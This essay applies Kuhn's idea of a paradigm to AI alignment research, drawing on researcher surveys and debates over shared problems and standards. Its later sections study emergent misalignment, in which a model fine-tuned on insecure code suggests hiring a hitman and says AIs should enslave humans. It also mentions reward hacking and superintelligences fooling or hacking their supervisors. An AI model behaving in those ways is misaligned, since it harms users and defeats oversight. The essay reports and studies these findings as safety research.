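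The paper leaves open the empirical question of how often the ideals conflict in practice. It proposes, for example, measuring how often interventions that reduce made-up answers also increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming. It accepts that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several ideals at once.

Their worry about policy doesn't depend on the size of the conflict. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish these ideals. A test for demographic bias has little in common with a test of whether a system can copy itself to other computers, so an official who orders an "alignment audit" could get the wrong one.

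### Agreement about problems in Kuhn

Disagreement about which problems are legitimate helped lead Kuhn to the idea of a paradigm, so this first meaning captures something he cared about. But such disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a field to be in what he called the pre-paradigm period.

Rival schools can agree that some problems are acute before they share a paradigm. According to Kuhn, a paradigm wins by solving a few of those problems better than its competitors do. The electricians before Franklin, for example, all knew that a theory of electricity would eventually have to deal with attraction and repulsion. Alignment researchers could likewise agree on a problem statement and still have no result that rival schools wanted to build on.

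Disagreement about the problem isn't sufficient to make a field preparadigmatic, because people who share a paradigm can also disagree about what counts as a problem. Einstein and Bohr, for example, disagreed about whether the inconsistency of the early quantum theory was a problem.

Kuhn also describes a different order, in which Franklin first succeeded in explaining the Leyden jar and researchers then agreed on which problems to study. Someone who follows Kuhn might therefore advise alignment researchers to stop arguing about the problem and wait for an impressive result to settle it.

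I think that advice is risky here, for a reason given in the 2021 essay. Electricians could let a successful theory define their subject and put off studying effects it explained badly, without serious harm. Alignment researchers want to solve a problem that exists whether or not their theories handle it well. If an impressive result drew them towards an easier problem, they would have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, but the AI systems they were worried about would be no safer.

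### How far researchers agree now

I know of no recent survey that asked alignment researchers to state the problem and then compared their answers, so the evidence is indirect.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 problems that alignment research could address, adapted from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. The reviewers call the list "noncanonical" and say that it reflects one particular view of the field. They matched about 70 research agendas to it:

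| Problem | Agendas |
| --- | --- |
| Goals may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| The other nine problems together | 36 |

The top three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches, and one problem, that the plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand, has no agenda. The field therefore appears to concentrate on a few problems, although the review's *Methodology* page explains that the matches are the reviewers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The researchers might describe their aims differently. The reviewers also say that they mostly capture work on problems that people can already write papers about, so the concentration may partly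 reflect what is publishable.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and each area got only a handful of ratings. The experts agreed closely that methods for evaluating AI systems are important, with a variance of 0.44 among 14 raters (a standard deviation of about 0.7 points). They disagreed more about the importance of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, where the variance was 2.63 among 12 raters (a standard deviation of about 1.6 points), a wide spread on a five-point scale.

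Eight raters mostly agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods is important, giving it a mean rating of 4.38. Seven raters disagreed strongly about feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations, and their mean rating was only 3.43. People can evidently agree that they need to understand neural networks but disagree about whether a leading way of doing so matters much.

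The survey can't show whether experts agree on the problem, because the questionnaire defined it for them. It defined importance as significantly reducing the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. O'Brien and colleagues also had to drop every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because they received too few ratings. The people who care most about social judiciousness probably work in those areas.

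One poll shows more clearly how people talk past one another. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited EA Forum readers to vote on contested statements, most of which a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), the organisation behind the poll, wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that the readers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who agreed tended to mean that it gets little attention relative to the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets a lot relative to common-sense views, so both could be right. CaML concludes that confusion over terms adds to disagreement in the field.

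The same poll also found a disagreement that better definitions probably wouldn't remove. The panel leaned towards agreeing that extra work on risks of astronomical suffering is more important than extra work on existential risks (+1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5), while the readers leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). The panel is a poor sample, though. By one reader's count, about five of its 14 members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience.

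Leaders in the field also disagree about priorities. The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders* arose partly from disagreements about how the community allocates its resources. Attendees at the associated summit heavily upvoted memos that argued for more emphasis on risks from *aligned* AI. People persuaded by those memos would think that much of the problem remains even if alignment is completely solved.

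Older evidence is harder to interpret. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a poll of about 125 alignment researchers, who on the whole did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. They broadly agreed on this, but they may have meant different things by "solve".

Researchers agree less across communities than within them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that most experts outside AI safety were unfamiliar with basic concepts that safety researchers broadly accept. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics mostly cite work from their own field.

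I think people who worry about AI catastrophe now share a rough list of problems but disagree about how to rank them, while the larger group who use the word "alignment" don't share the list. At least one alignment writer goes further, arguing that the field agrees on its goals and is confused only about how to reach them. The evidence above doesn't rule that out for the people who worry about catastrophe.

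### What to do without an agreed problem

If this is what someone means by "preparadigmatic", the natural response is deconfusion, since careful definition can improve a vague problem statement. It also makes sense for different groups to pursue different versions of the problem at once, because nobody yet knows which version is right, and a result about one may help with another.

Authors can also say which version they assume. Jha and colleagues ask them to name what they want to align and the standard they want to align it with, and want major conferences to have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment work. They also suggest narrower terms for what researchers can study today, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on whether a current model has desirable preferences. Readers could then accept an experiment's result without accepting that it bears on takeover.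 But the commenter who doubted that anyone was demanding a paradigm also feared that statements of assumptions would become boilerplate and make posts harder to read.

A single benchmark or official problem list for the whole field is much harder to justify on these grounds. In the discussion of PabloAMC's post, Jaime Sevilla suggested that the effective altruism and LessWrong communities should create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leave academics to solve it. ImageNet was a competition in recognising the contents of photographs, and AlexNet, the neural network that won it in 2012, helped start the boom in deep learning. The organisers of ImageNet could check an answer against a label people had already given the photograph, but alignment researchers don't agree on what the labels should be.

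Lukas Gloor objected in the same discussion that if the concrete problems are too watered down, they will mislead people into thinking that alignment is easier than it is. PabloAMC was willing to accept some of this, and thought that having researchers sometimes optimise for the measure instead of the goal would be better than being unable to measure much progress. The risk is easier to accept if there are several benchmarks, each tied to a stated version of the problem, because a mistake in one then misleads only the people who work on it.

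## Second meaning: researchers do not share methods or standards of good work

One LessWrong commenter takes "pre-paradigmatic" to mean, among other things, that alignment researchers have not yet worked out what counts as good work. The commenter places alignment well towards the chemistry end of a scale that runs from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory. If this is right, two researchers could agree on a description of the alignment problem, read the same paper, and still have no shared way to decide whether it had made progress.

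### What a frame is

John Wentworth bases career advice on a similar idea in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for people who want to study alignment without following someone else's agenda. He equates a paradigm with "a set of shared frames" and writes that alignment doesn't have one. A frame here is a way of dividing up a problem that determines which questions and tools seem relevant.

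Another essay by the same author describes telephone engineers designing a long-distance line on which calls on different channels leak into one another. The cable team wants as much bandwidth as possible and expects the encoding team to work out how to use it. The encoding team wants the cable to keep the calls apart. Each team wonders why the other isn't more interested in its questions. Without realising it, they disagree about whether a clever encoding can get nearly the full capacity out of any cable. Claude Shannon's information theory showed that it can, so engineers could design the cable and the encoding separately.

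A sceptical reader asked whether talking about frames is just a way of describing the discovery of important truths, and pointed out that the essay gives no example of two competing frames that are both correct. The telephone example is open to this objection, because Shannon's theorems show that the cable team was right.

Kuhn gives a better example, in which someone asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Neither had made a mistake, and their disagreement did little harm because they worked in separate specialties and didn't need to agree. The disagreement would matter more if they had to judge each other's work on the same problem, as alignment researchers often do.

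### Wentworth's argument for outsiders

Wentworth claims that alignment researchers lack the right frames as well as the answers. He says alignment is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, on technology that nobody has invented, so finding the right frames is a central part of the job. He is pretty sure that the existing frames aren't enough and thinks the field needs people who will come up with new ones. Independent researchers are well placed to do this because they aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and organisations. He advises newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

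This argument is weakest where it moves from missing frames to independent researchers. People free of the existing frames won't necessarily find better ones. Wentworth himself passes on the researcher Adam Shimi's warning that most people who try a direction "no one else has tried" end up in the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. Another researcher, replying to Wentworth elsewhere, thought new directions often emerge while people refine old ones, but also credited most of the field's deepest insights to ideas from other disciplines.

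Kuhn gives some support to both sides. He writes that the person who proposes a new paradigm is usually young or new to the field, but he is describing mature sciences in crisis. The Leyden jar, by contrast, came from members of an existing school.

The premise about technology is also weaker than it was in 2021, because researchers can now experiment on highly capable AI systems. But they disagree on how much those experiments reveal about the systems that worry them most, so they may still need new frames.

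Because alignment researchers cannot assume that readers share their frame, Wentworth tells newcomers to spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose their problems, why their tools look promising, what results they expect and what success would look like. Much of this will rest on intuition, so he advises them to trace where their intuitions came from without trying to formalise everything. Explaining their work this way is how researchers get funding and useful comments, and he also calls it a necessary step towards a paradigm for the field.

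Other researchers are explaining their own frames too, so newcomers have a lot to read, much of it informal. They need this reading to learn which strategies have failed and to pick up enough jargon for others to understand them. Wentworth invites readers to suggest more reading in the comments, but thinks this may start an argument over which ideas are any good for beginners. He treats such disagreement as a sign that the field is preparadigmatic.

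### Optics before Newton

Wentworth illustrates the drawbacks of lacking shared methods by quoting Kuhn on optics before Newton. Writers could not take any common body of belief for granted, so each felt forced to rebuild the field from its foundations. They were fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss, because there was no standard set of methods or phenomena. They often addressed their books as much to rival schools as to nature. Wentworth says this "very much applies to alignment research".

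In the full passage, Kuhn is both harsher on the schools and kinder to them than in the part quoted. One school held that light consists of particles that come off bodies, another that it is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that the medium interacts with something the eye gives off. As in electricity, each school emphasised the phenomena its own theory explained best. Kuhn says all the schools contributed concepts, phenomena and techniques that Newton used, and insists that their members were scientists. Yet he thinks someone who surveyed the period might well conclude that the net result was "something less than science".

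Wentworth's quotation begins right after those words. It ends just before Kuhn adds that the same pattern is familiar in several creative fields and is compatible with significant discovery.

Near the end of the book, Kuhn explains how scientists could produce something less than science. Each school makes progress by its own standards, but progress is very hard to find outside the schools because each keeps questioning the foundations of the others. For example, people who complain that philosophy makes no progress mean that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has failed to progress. Similarly, people in agent foundations could see a new theorem about agents as a clear advance while other alignment researchers wonder what it is for.

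Kuhn describes the optical writers here without recommending that anyone imitate them. They rebuilt the foundations of their field because they felt forced to, and electrical research became more effective partly because electricians no longer had to rebuild theirs. Kuhn does say in the 1969 Postscript that his theory has consequences for how scientists should behave if they want to succeed, but he uses the optical writers as a contrast to the kind of science whose success he wants to explain.

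Wentworth also treats the explaining as a burden. His practical advice is sensible regardless of Kuhn's account of optics, because readers who don't share an author's starting point need to be told what it is. Kuhn gives less support to his claim that such discussion is a necessary step towards a paradigm. Kuhn writes that debates about methods, problems and standards are frequent before a paradigm but "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement". Franklin's success ended the electricians' debates, and one critic thinks that popular writing on LessWrong, including Wentworth's, distorts this part of Kuhn.

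Alignment writing shows some signs of the same pattern. One commenter distinguished two ways to do preparadigmatic research, criticizing somebody else's paradigm and finding a useful new one. In the commenter's experience, almost all the published work in MIRI's style on the Alignment Forum was criticism, because social media rewards it much more, even on an unusually polite forum. The commenter saw much less of this in academic papers about alignment. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the venue matters, and that people who have to keep defending their frames may drift into attacking other people's.

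### How to fund work that people rank differently

Funders still have to decide which research to pay for. In the comments on his guide, Wentworth described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had evaluated grant applications. They disagreed strongly about what matters most in alignment and thought they would probably rank applications very differently. But they guessed that they would mostly agree about which applications were good enough to fund. Each would accept a project if it would be valuable on some plausible view, even one he thought was probably wrong.

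They were speculating and didn't compare actual rankings. If they were right, though, two researchers can share a minimum standard without sharing a standard of excellence. Wentworth acknowledged that funding everything plausible depended on money being abundant at the time. A funder who can afford only one in ten of the plausible projects has to rank them, so disagreement about which are best matters again.

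The minimum standard is fairly demanding. Wentworth recommends that applicants answer two questions named after the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guesses that a large majority of people with clear answers to both get funded, though he thinks it's possible to get funded without them.

According to Kuhn, scientists in mature fields can concentrate on problems they have good reason to think they can solve, whereas engineers and many doctors must take on urgent problems whether or not they have the tools. He suspects this is one reason natural scientists solve problems faster than social scientists, who often defend their choice of problem by its social importance. Alignment researchers are closer to the engineers, since they can't drop an urgent problem just because it looks intractable. But knowing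 that a problem is important doesn't help much in judging whether a particular piece of work on it is good, and researchers may follow a plausible plan for years before anybody can tell.

Some disagreement about rankings is useful. Kuhn argues that when scientists apply the same values differently, they spread the community's risks. If they all embraced every new theory, science would stop, and if none of them ever took a chance on one, there would be few or no revolutions. Funders with different tastes could spread the risks of alignment research in the same way, as long as funders who share one taste don't control most of the money.

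The lack of standards can also become an excuse. One researcher complains that alignment theorists use words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their work from falsification, and notes that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI takeoff has begun. Theorists can reasonably answer that nobody has agreed on a test, but they can still say what would make them give up their approach.

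### Agreement about what counts as progress

Standards come up more directly in a LessWrong dialogue between two people interested in how the site could help research. Its author, the writer who doubted that people on the site share a meaning of "preparadigmatic", says that most of them don't seem to have read Kuhn. The author uses "paradigmatic" to mean that a field has reached a lot of agreement about what is and isn't progress, and compares a research field to a collective mind, in which people's efforts add up only if they point in roughly the same direction.

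Kuhn writes that social scientists argue at length about whether their fields are really sciences. He predicts that they will stop worrying when they agree about their past and present accomplishments, not when they find a definition of "science". He suggests that economists argue about this less than other social scientists because they agree about economics.

One participant in the dialogue used to want alignment to become paradigmatic, assuming that most of the work happens after that point. They now think that getting the paradigm right is at least as much of the work, and would prefer a field that can repeatedly create a paradigm, notice that it is failing and create another. The other participant asked whether this wouldn't happen anyway, since the flaws of a first paradigm tend to prompt a second. The first participant wasn't sure, because a flawed paradigm gives people something definite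 to improve on but may also make them more reluctant to change.

Optics went through such a cycle. In Kuhn's account, physicists took light to be particles after Newton's *Opticks*, waves after the work of Young and Fresnel in the early nineteenth century, and photons from the early twentieth. Each paradigm lasted about a century, a pace far too slow for people who worry about AI. Wentworth seems to expect several rounds too. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts a conversation in which he guessed that the right paradigm for alignment was "maybe 3" paradigms away.

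Writers differ on how harmful it is to agree on a wrong paradigm before the right one is found. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's maxim that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", and thinks electrical research supports it. The essay with the telephone engineers leans toward the opposite view. If the engineers all wrongly agree to ignore interference between calls, they may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a useless cable, whereas engineers who know they disagree can at least hold off. When a reader suggested that a slightly wrong frame might still be useful, the author agreed that less wrong frames do less harm, especially while nobody knows the right one.

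The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the harm a wrong frame does depends on how people use it and how soon they notice the mistake. Physicists lost little by looking for the pressure that light particles would exert under Newton's theory. A wrong frame for alignment would do similarly little harm if experiments exposed it early, but it could be disastrous if people relied on it to build a system they couldn't correct.

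### Can a community check its own judgment?

The dialogue's participants disagreed most about how to improve evaluation. Research communities already decide informally whose work is good, and the opinions of respected people count for more, just as search engines give more weight to links from popular pages. The author wanted to improve this process deliberately. The proposals included changes to LessWrong's voting system, a journal whose editors would pick out important alignment research, and tokens that people could spend to have a post reviewed for 10 to 15 hours.

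The other participant expected any deliberate ranking built from social judgments to do worse than no ranking. They thought people would find it easier to chase the score than to do good research, and would follow trends that might never have started if everyone had judged for themselves. They wanted to be extremely careful about promoting signals further removed from reality. The author replied that when people do research together, their contact with reality always goes through other people. But the author had already conceded that ordinary popularity will distort evaluation in alignment wherever people aren't building things that visibly work or fail.

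Kuhn would agree with the author that a scientific community is the judge of its own work. But he also says that such a community gives the most weight to demonstrated ability to solve puzzles. Physicists can't make a failed prediction succeed by voting for it. Alignment researchers have fewer checks of this kind, so the worry about rankings is more serious for them. This worry applies much less to the long reviews than to the voting system, because reviews give reasons that readers can check and reject, and scores don't.

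One commenter on the dialogue proposed testing whether consensus is accurate by comparing which results from several years ago researchers now consider progress with how highly researchers rated the same results earlier. The commenter suggested forum votes and citations as rough measures. If researchers earlier overlooked most of the results that now look important, today's consensus probably deserves little trust either.

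This is a good idea and fairly easy to carry out, but the design needs some changes. If researchers look only at results that people admire now, they will learn how often earlier judges overlooked good work, but not how often those judges praised work that has since been forgotten. It would be better to take all the work from a given year and compare its earlier ratings with its current ones.

A close match would also be hard to interpret. A post that gets many votes in its first week attracts more readers and more citations, so it might look important years later even if it was wrong. The later judgment is more reliable if it rests on something the first readers couldn't have known, such as whether a method worked on newer models. A mismatch would be more informative, because it would show that at least one of the two judgments was wrong.

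### Working without common standards, and how to tell when they arrive

If alignment is preparadigmatic in this sense, authors have good reason to explain their assumptions, as Wentworth recommends. He also recommends putting examples before the general explanation, because readers with different backgrounds often skip dense mathematics. Putting examples first fits Kuhn's account of how students learn from exemplars.

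It also makes sense to have people from rival schools review one another's work, although they may find doing so unpleasant. In the Postscript, Kuhn compares rival groups of scientists to communities that speak different languages, and says that most people find translation between them threatening. He suggests starting with concrete results that both groups can describe in the same words but only one can yet explain. Each group can usually produce a few. A reviewer asked whether an entire agenda is promising will probably fall back on their own school's views. It would be more useful to ask whether the work contains a result that the reviewer accepts but couldn't have got by their own methods. Kuhn warns that such results persuade some people, especially newcomers, but usually don't settle the matter until late in the dispute.

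Researchers can share standards without writing down a complete set. Kuhn points out that scientists can agree that Newton or Lavoisier permanently solved a group of problems and still disagree about what makes the solutions permanent. Scientists start looking for explicit rules when they feel unsure of the solutions they use as models. If a committee drew up criteria for good alignment research, each school might therefore read them in its own way.

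One sign of shared standards in alignment would be that authors cite a standard text instead of justifying their starting points, as electricity researchers increasingly could after Franklin. But this could also happen if the field split into groups that each had their own standard text and ignored one another. A stricter test would be to remove the names from a set of papers and ask researchers from several schools to rank them. If the rankings were similar, and still looked right several years later, it would be hard to argue that the schools had no common idea of good work. Respondents to the 2025 expert survey were split over feature and circuit analysis, which suggests that alignment researchers would not pass this test yet.

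## Third meaning: no achievement yet serves everyone as a model

Kuhn thinks scientists get most of their common standards from solved problems that they all admire. Researchers in a field without one would therefore find it hard to judge the field's work, as alignment researchers find it hard to judge research on features and circuits. Some people who call alignment preparadigmatic mean that it lacks such a solved problem. The field has plenty of results, but none that all the rival schools build on as an exemplar.

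In a short LessWrong post, one critic argues that Wentworth distorts Kuhn and warns that people may badly misunderstand the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic. The critic reads Kuhn as saying that a paradigm is basically an approach to solving problems that has proved to work. The critic relies on a sentence where Kuhn says that paradigms gain their status by outdoing their competitors on "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". The critic infers that a paradigm for alignment would have to solve problems that people with other approaches also think are important, and that researchers should therefore find out what those problems are and try to solve them.

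### Whom to impress

The critic names five people whose opinions could guide this search. They match the groups in *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, a rough map of how people in the field think about AI risk:

| Person | Cluster | Typical outlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Catastrophe is very likely; the work is very different from mainstream machine learning |
| Dan Hendrycks | Structural risk | Catastrophe is more likely than not, because of systemic pressures and interactions between many AIs |
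| Paul Christiano | Constellation (named after a shared office) | More optimistic; worried about AI that seeks power; fairly conceptual work |
| Jan Leike | Prosaic | Experiments on machine learning systems; sceptical of conceptual arguments |
| David Bau | Mainstream | Closest to ordinary machine learning; usually more worried about misuse than misalignment |

The map comes with a warning that it loses a lot of detail and that the clusters agree about many things. Even so, it may be hard to find a problem that all five people consider important. Soares mostly worries about systems far more capable than people, while Bau's cluster puts less effort into working backwards from specific threats.

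The critic disagrees with Wentworth about why researchers from different schools should talk to each other. Wentworth tells newcomers to explain their frames at length, as a necessary step towards a paradigm. The critic answers that somebody has to produce research that people generally find impressive, which shows that at least part of that person's frame is correct. The critic doesn't think researchers arrive at a paradigm by exchanging ideas until they all accept a weighted average of their frames. On this view, researchers should talk to their rivals mainly to learn which problems those rivals care about, and then work on those problems using their own frames.

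In a later edit, the critic conceded that researchers must first develop their frames enough to solve some problems. This makes the practical dispute much smaller, because most of the newcomers Wentworth addresses are still at that stage.

### What Kuhn says next

The critic places the quoted sentence in chapter 2 of Kuhn's book, but it is in chapter 3, on normal science. The mistake is trivial, but the lines after the quotation weaken the critic's reading. There Kuhn says that a new paradigm's success is at first "largely a promise of success". His examples are Aristotle's analysis of motion, Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions, Lavoisier's use of the balance and Maxwell's mathematics of the electromagnetic field.

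So "proved to work" is too strong. Rivals have to decide whether a promise is worth years of their careers, and sensible people can disagree about that. But the lower standard also makes it easier for alignment to acquire an exemplar. A partial success could be enough if it made other people want to continue the work. It wouldn't have to align a superintelligence, or even fully solve one of the problems on the field's lists.

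The critic may also be requiring too many researchers to accept an achievement before it counts as a model. Kuhn writes that the older schools gradually disappear once somebody produces a synthesis that attracts most of the *next generation's* practitioners. Franklin's theory became the paradigm even though Nollet never accepted it. In alignment, what newcomers choose to work on is therefore as important for identifying an exemplar as whether Soares and Bau are both impressed.

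The electricians didn't follow the critic's advice either. The fluid theorists invented the Leyden jar while pursuing their own school's interest in conduction. They couldn't have learned from their rivals that the jar was an important problem, because it didn't exist yet. This partly supports Wentworth, who wants people to develop new frames before the rest of the field sees the point of them.

It took a theory as well as the jar to unite the electricians. Kuhn writes that Franklin and his immediate successors produced the first theory that could account about equally well for nearly all the effects the various schools had started from, and that it could therefore serve as a common paradigm. Wentworth's advice fits the earlier stage, when one school's private interest led to the discovery of the jar. The critic's advice fits the later stage, when the theory built on that discovery spread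 because it also dealt with problems that other schools cared about.

### A test case: emergent misalignment

At least one recent alignment result has attracted enough follow-up work to test against Kuhn's two criteria for a paradigm. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a phenomenon they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. The comparison with Kuhn that follows is not theirs.

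The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help, and the reply was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But its answers to unrelated questions also changed. It suggested that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman, and it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, another model acting as judge rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

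Betley and colleagues compared the model with three kinds of control:

- models that they trained in a very similar way on secure code
- models that they trained to comply with harmful requests
- models that they trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching

None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The last is the most informative because its code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, as well as what it writes.

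The team found the effect by accident. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, they had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate. Like the fluid theorists, they were pursuing their own interest when they found something that other people wanted to explain.

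### Did it win people over from rival schools?

Kuhn's first criterion is that an achievement draws a lasting group of adherents away from competing ways of working. Emergent misalignment did attract attention. Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate how surprising they would find a list of possible findings, which included the real ones. According to Owain Evans, who supervised the project, these researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

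thezvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central member of the MIRI cluster, who wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to mean that a model's good traits are tangled up with one another, so people might be able to get more useful work out of AI before it turns on them. But he added that it "doesn't change the final equilibrium", and still expected a sufficiently capable AI to decide to kill everyone. Yudkowsky was impressed by work from another school, as the critic recommends, and kept his own school's conclusion.

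Another researcher, looking back on 2025, considered the correlation between bad traits in current models the year's great safety discovery. This researcher had thought that training a model's character was separate from alignment training and less important, but was no longer sure. That is closer to the kind of change Kuhn describes, though it is one person's change of mind.

The result has also influenced work in neighbouring subjects. *Concept Influence* (2026) is about tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. It draws on "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that seem to control character traits. Researchers studied these vectors partly to explain emergent misalignment. In the philosophy of mind, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as the clearest sign that persona vectors affect a model's behaviour in almost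 every context.

The phenomenon has attracted wide interest but few converts. Interpretability researchers examined it with their own tools, and philosophers used it in an argument about minds, but neither group had to give up anything it already believed. The first criterion is therefore at best partly satisfied.

Some people doubt that the effect is as broad as its name implies. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the misalignment rate fell from 20% on the selected questions to 5.7% on questions the team had fixed in advance. A model trained to accept harmful requests scored 5.2% on the latter. The same commenter didn't see why anyone would present a follow-up study as a Kuhnian revolution, since the study had obtained much stronger effects by replacing code with bad advice, which is far more like the test questions. A reply defended the study, arguing that going from a wrong vitamin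 recommendation to advice about murdering a husband is already a big jump.

### The puzzles it left

Emergent misalignment does much better on Kuhn's second criterion, that an achievement leaves problems for others to solve. Researchers soon produced the effect with risky financial advice, dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and examples of cheating on harmless tasks. Betley and colleagues themselves produced it with sequences full of numbers such as 666, and also found it in a base model, one that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. The base model result counts against the popular explanation that the effect depends on how companies train their assistants.

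*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) brought measurements to the dispute about breadth by testing whether misalignment spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data. The study took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each was from the centre of its representations of the training prompts. The nearer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper averages scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses each model's best-performing layer, so the relationship is probably looser for individual prompts. But the finding supports the sceptical commenter's guess that misalignment spreads in proportion to similarity.

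Li and colleagues also reformatted the training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards, which makes this finding more credible.

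Other groups tried to undo the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than people had claimed. But they reproduced the basic effect, and they worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so their results count more against the claims about quick recovery than against the effect itself.

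The hardest puzzle is why the effect happens. One popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already latent in the model, and that different misaligned models share a "misalignment direction" in their internal activity. Li and colleagues dispute both parts. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and on financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. When they prompted models to play an evil persona, distance from the training data was unrelated to how badly the models answered.

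Supporters of persona explanations are still refining them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a set of directions from a model's activity eliminates its misalignment, but removing the same directions from the training updates does not. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores a different possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in different personas. If the assistant still turned harmful, the damage wouldn't be necessary for the misalignment.

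This is close to what Kuhn means by a puzzle, since researchers know roughly what a solution would look like and can expect to find one if they are good enough. But they can't yet compare their solutions properly. The benchmark paper *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) argues that demonstrations have multiplied while the way of measuring them has barely changed. Most studies still use a small set of questions and report a single rate. The main explanations are a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process. These make competing predictions, but their supporters use different models, data and code, so nobody can test one explanation against another.

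Domingues and colleagues therefore put 8 models and 13 training datasets through the same procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour can misbehave in very different ways. Their control models, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, showed almost no effect. These results partly answer the worry that the phenomenon depends on eight well-chosen questions.

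### A Leyden jar without a Franklin

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have a recipe that anyone can follow. They train a model on something narrow and harmful, then ask it about something else. Betley and colleagues published their code and datasets, so other groups could start quickly. The recipe fits Masterman's idea that a science begins with a trick that works.

Kuhn's exemplars include a solution, however, and here researchers share only the problem. Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like the Leyden jar than like Franklin's explanation of it. An explanation comparable to Franklin's would have to predict, before training, which datasets will misalign a model and how broadly. It would also have to work on data from groups who favour other explanations. Li and colleagues can do part of this. They can predict which questions will draw the worst answers from a model after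 training on data already known to be harmful, but this falls short of predicting whether a new dataset is dangerous.

Even a complete explanation might unite only the people who study how models generalise from their training. Yudkowsky could accept every detail of it and still think that a superintelligence would not follow the pattern. Franklin's rivals had no similar reason to say that his theory left out the electrical effects that mattered most to them.

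### Other candidates

Explicit claims that some other alignment result is an exemplar are hard to find. The nearest thing is the credit people give to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits it with turning philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda. The agenda consists of five problems, including reward hacking (when a system exploits loopholes in how people score it) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check). The list has given many researchers problems to work on, but it doesn't include a solved problem that would show newcomers what success looks like.

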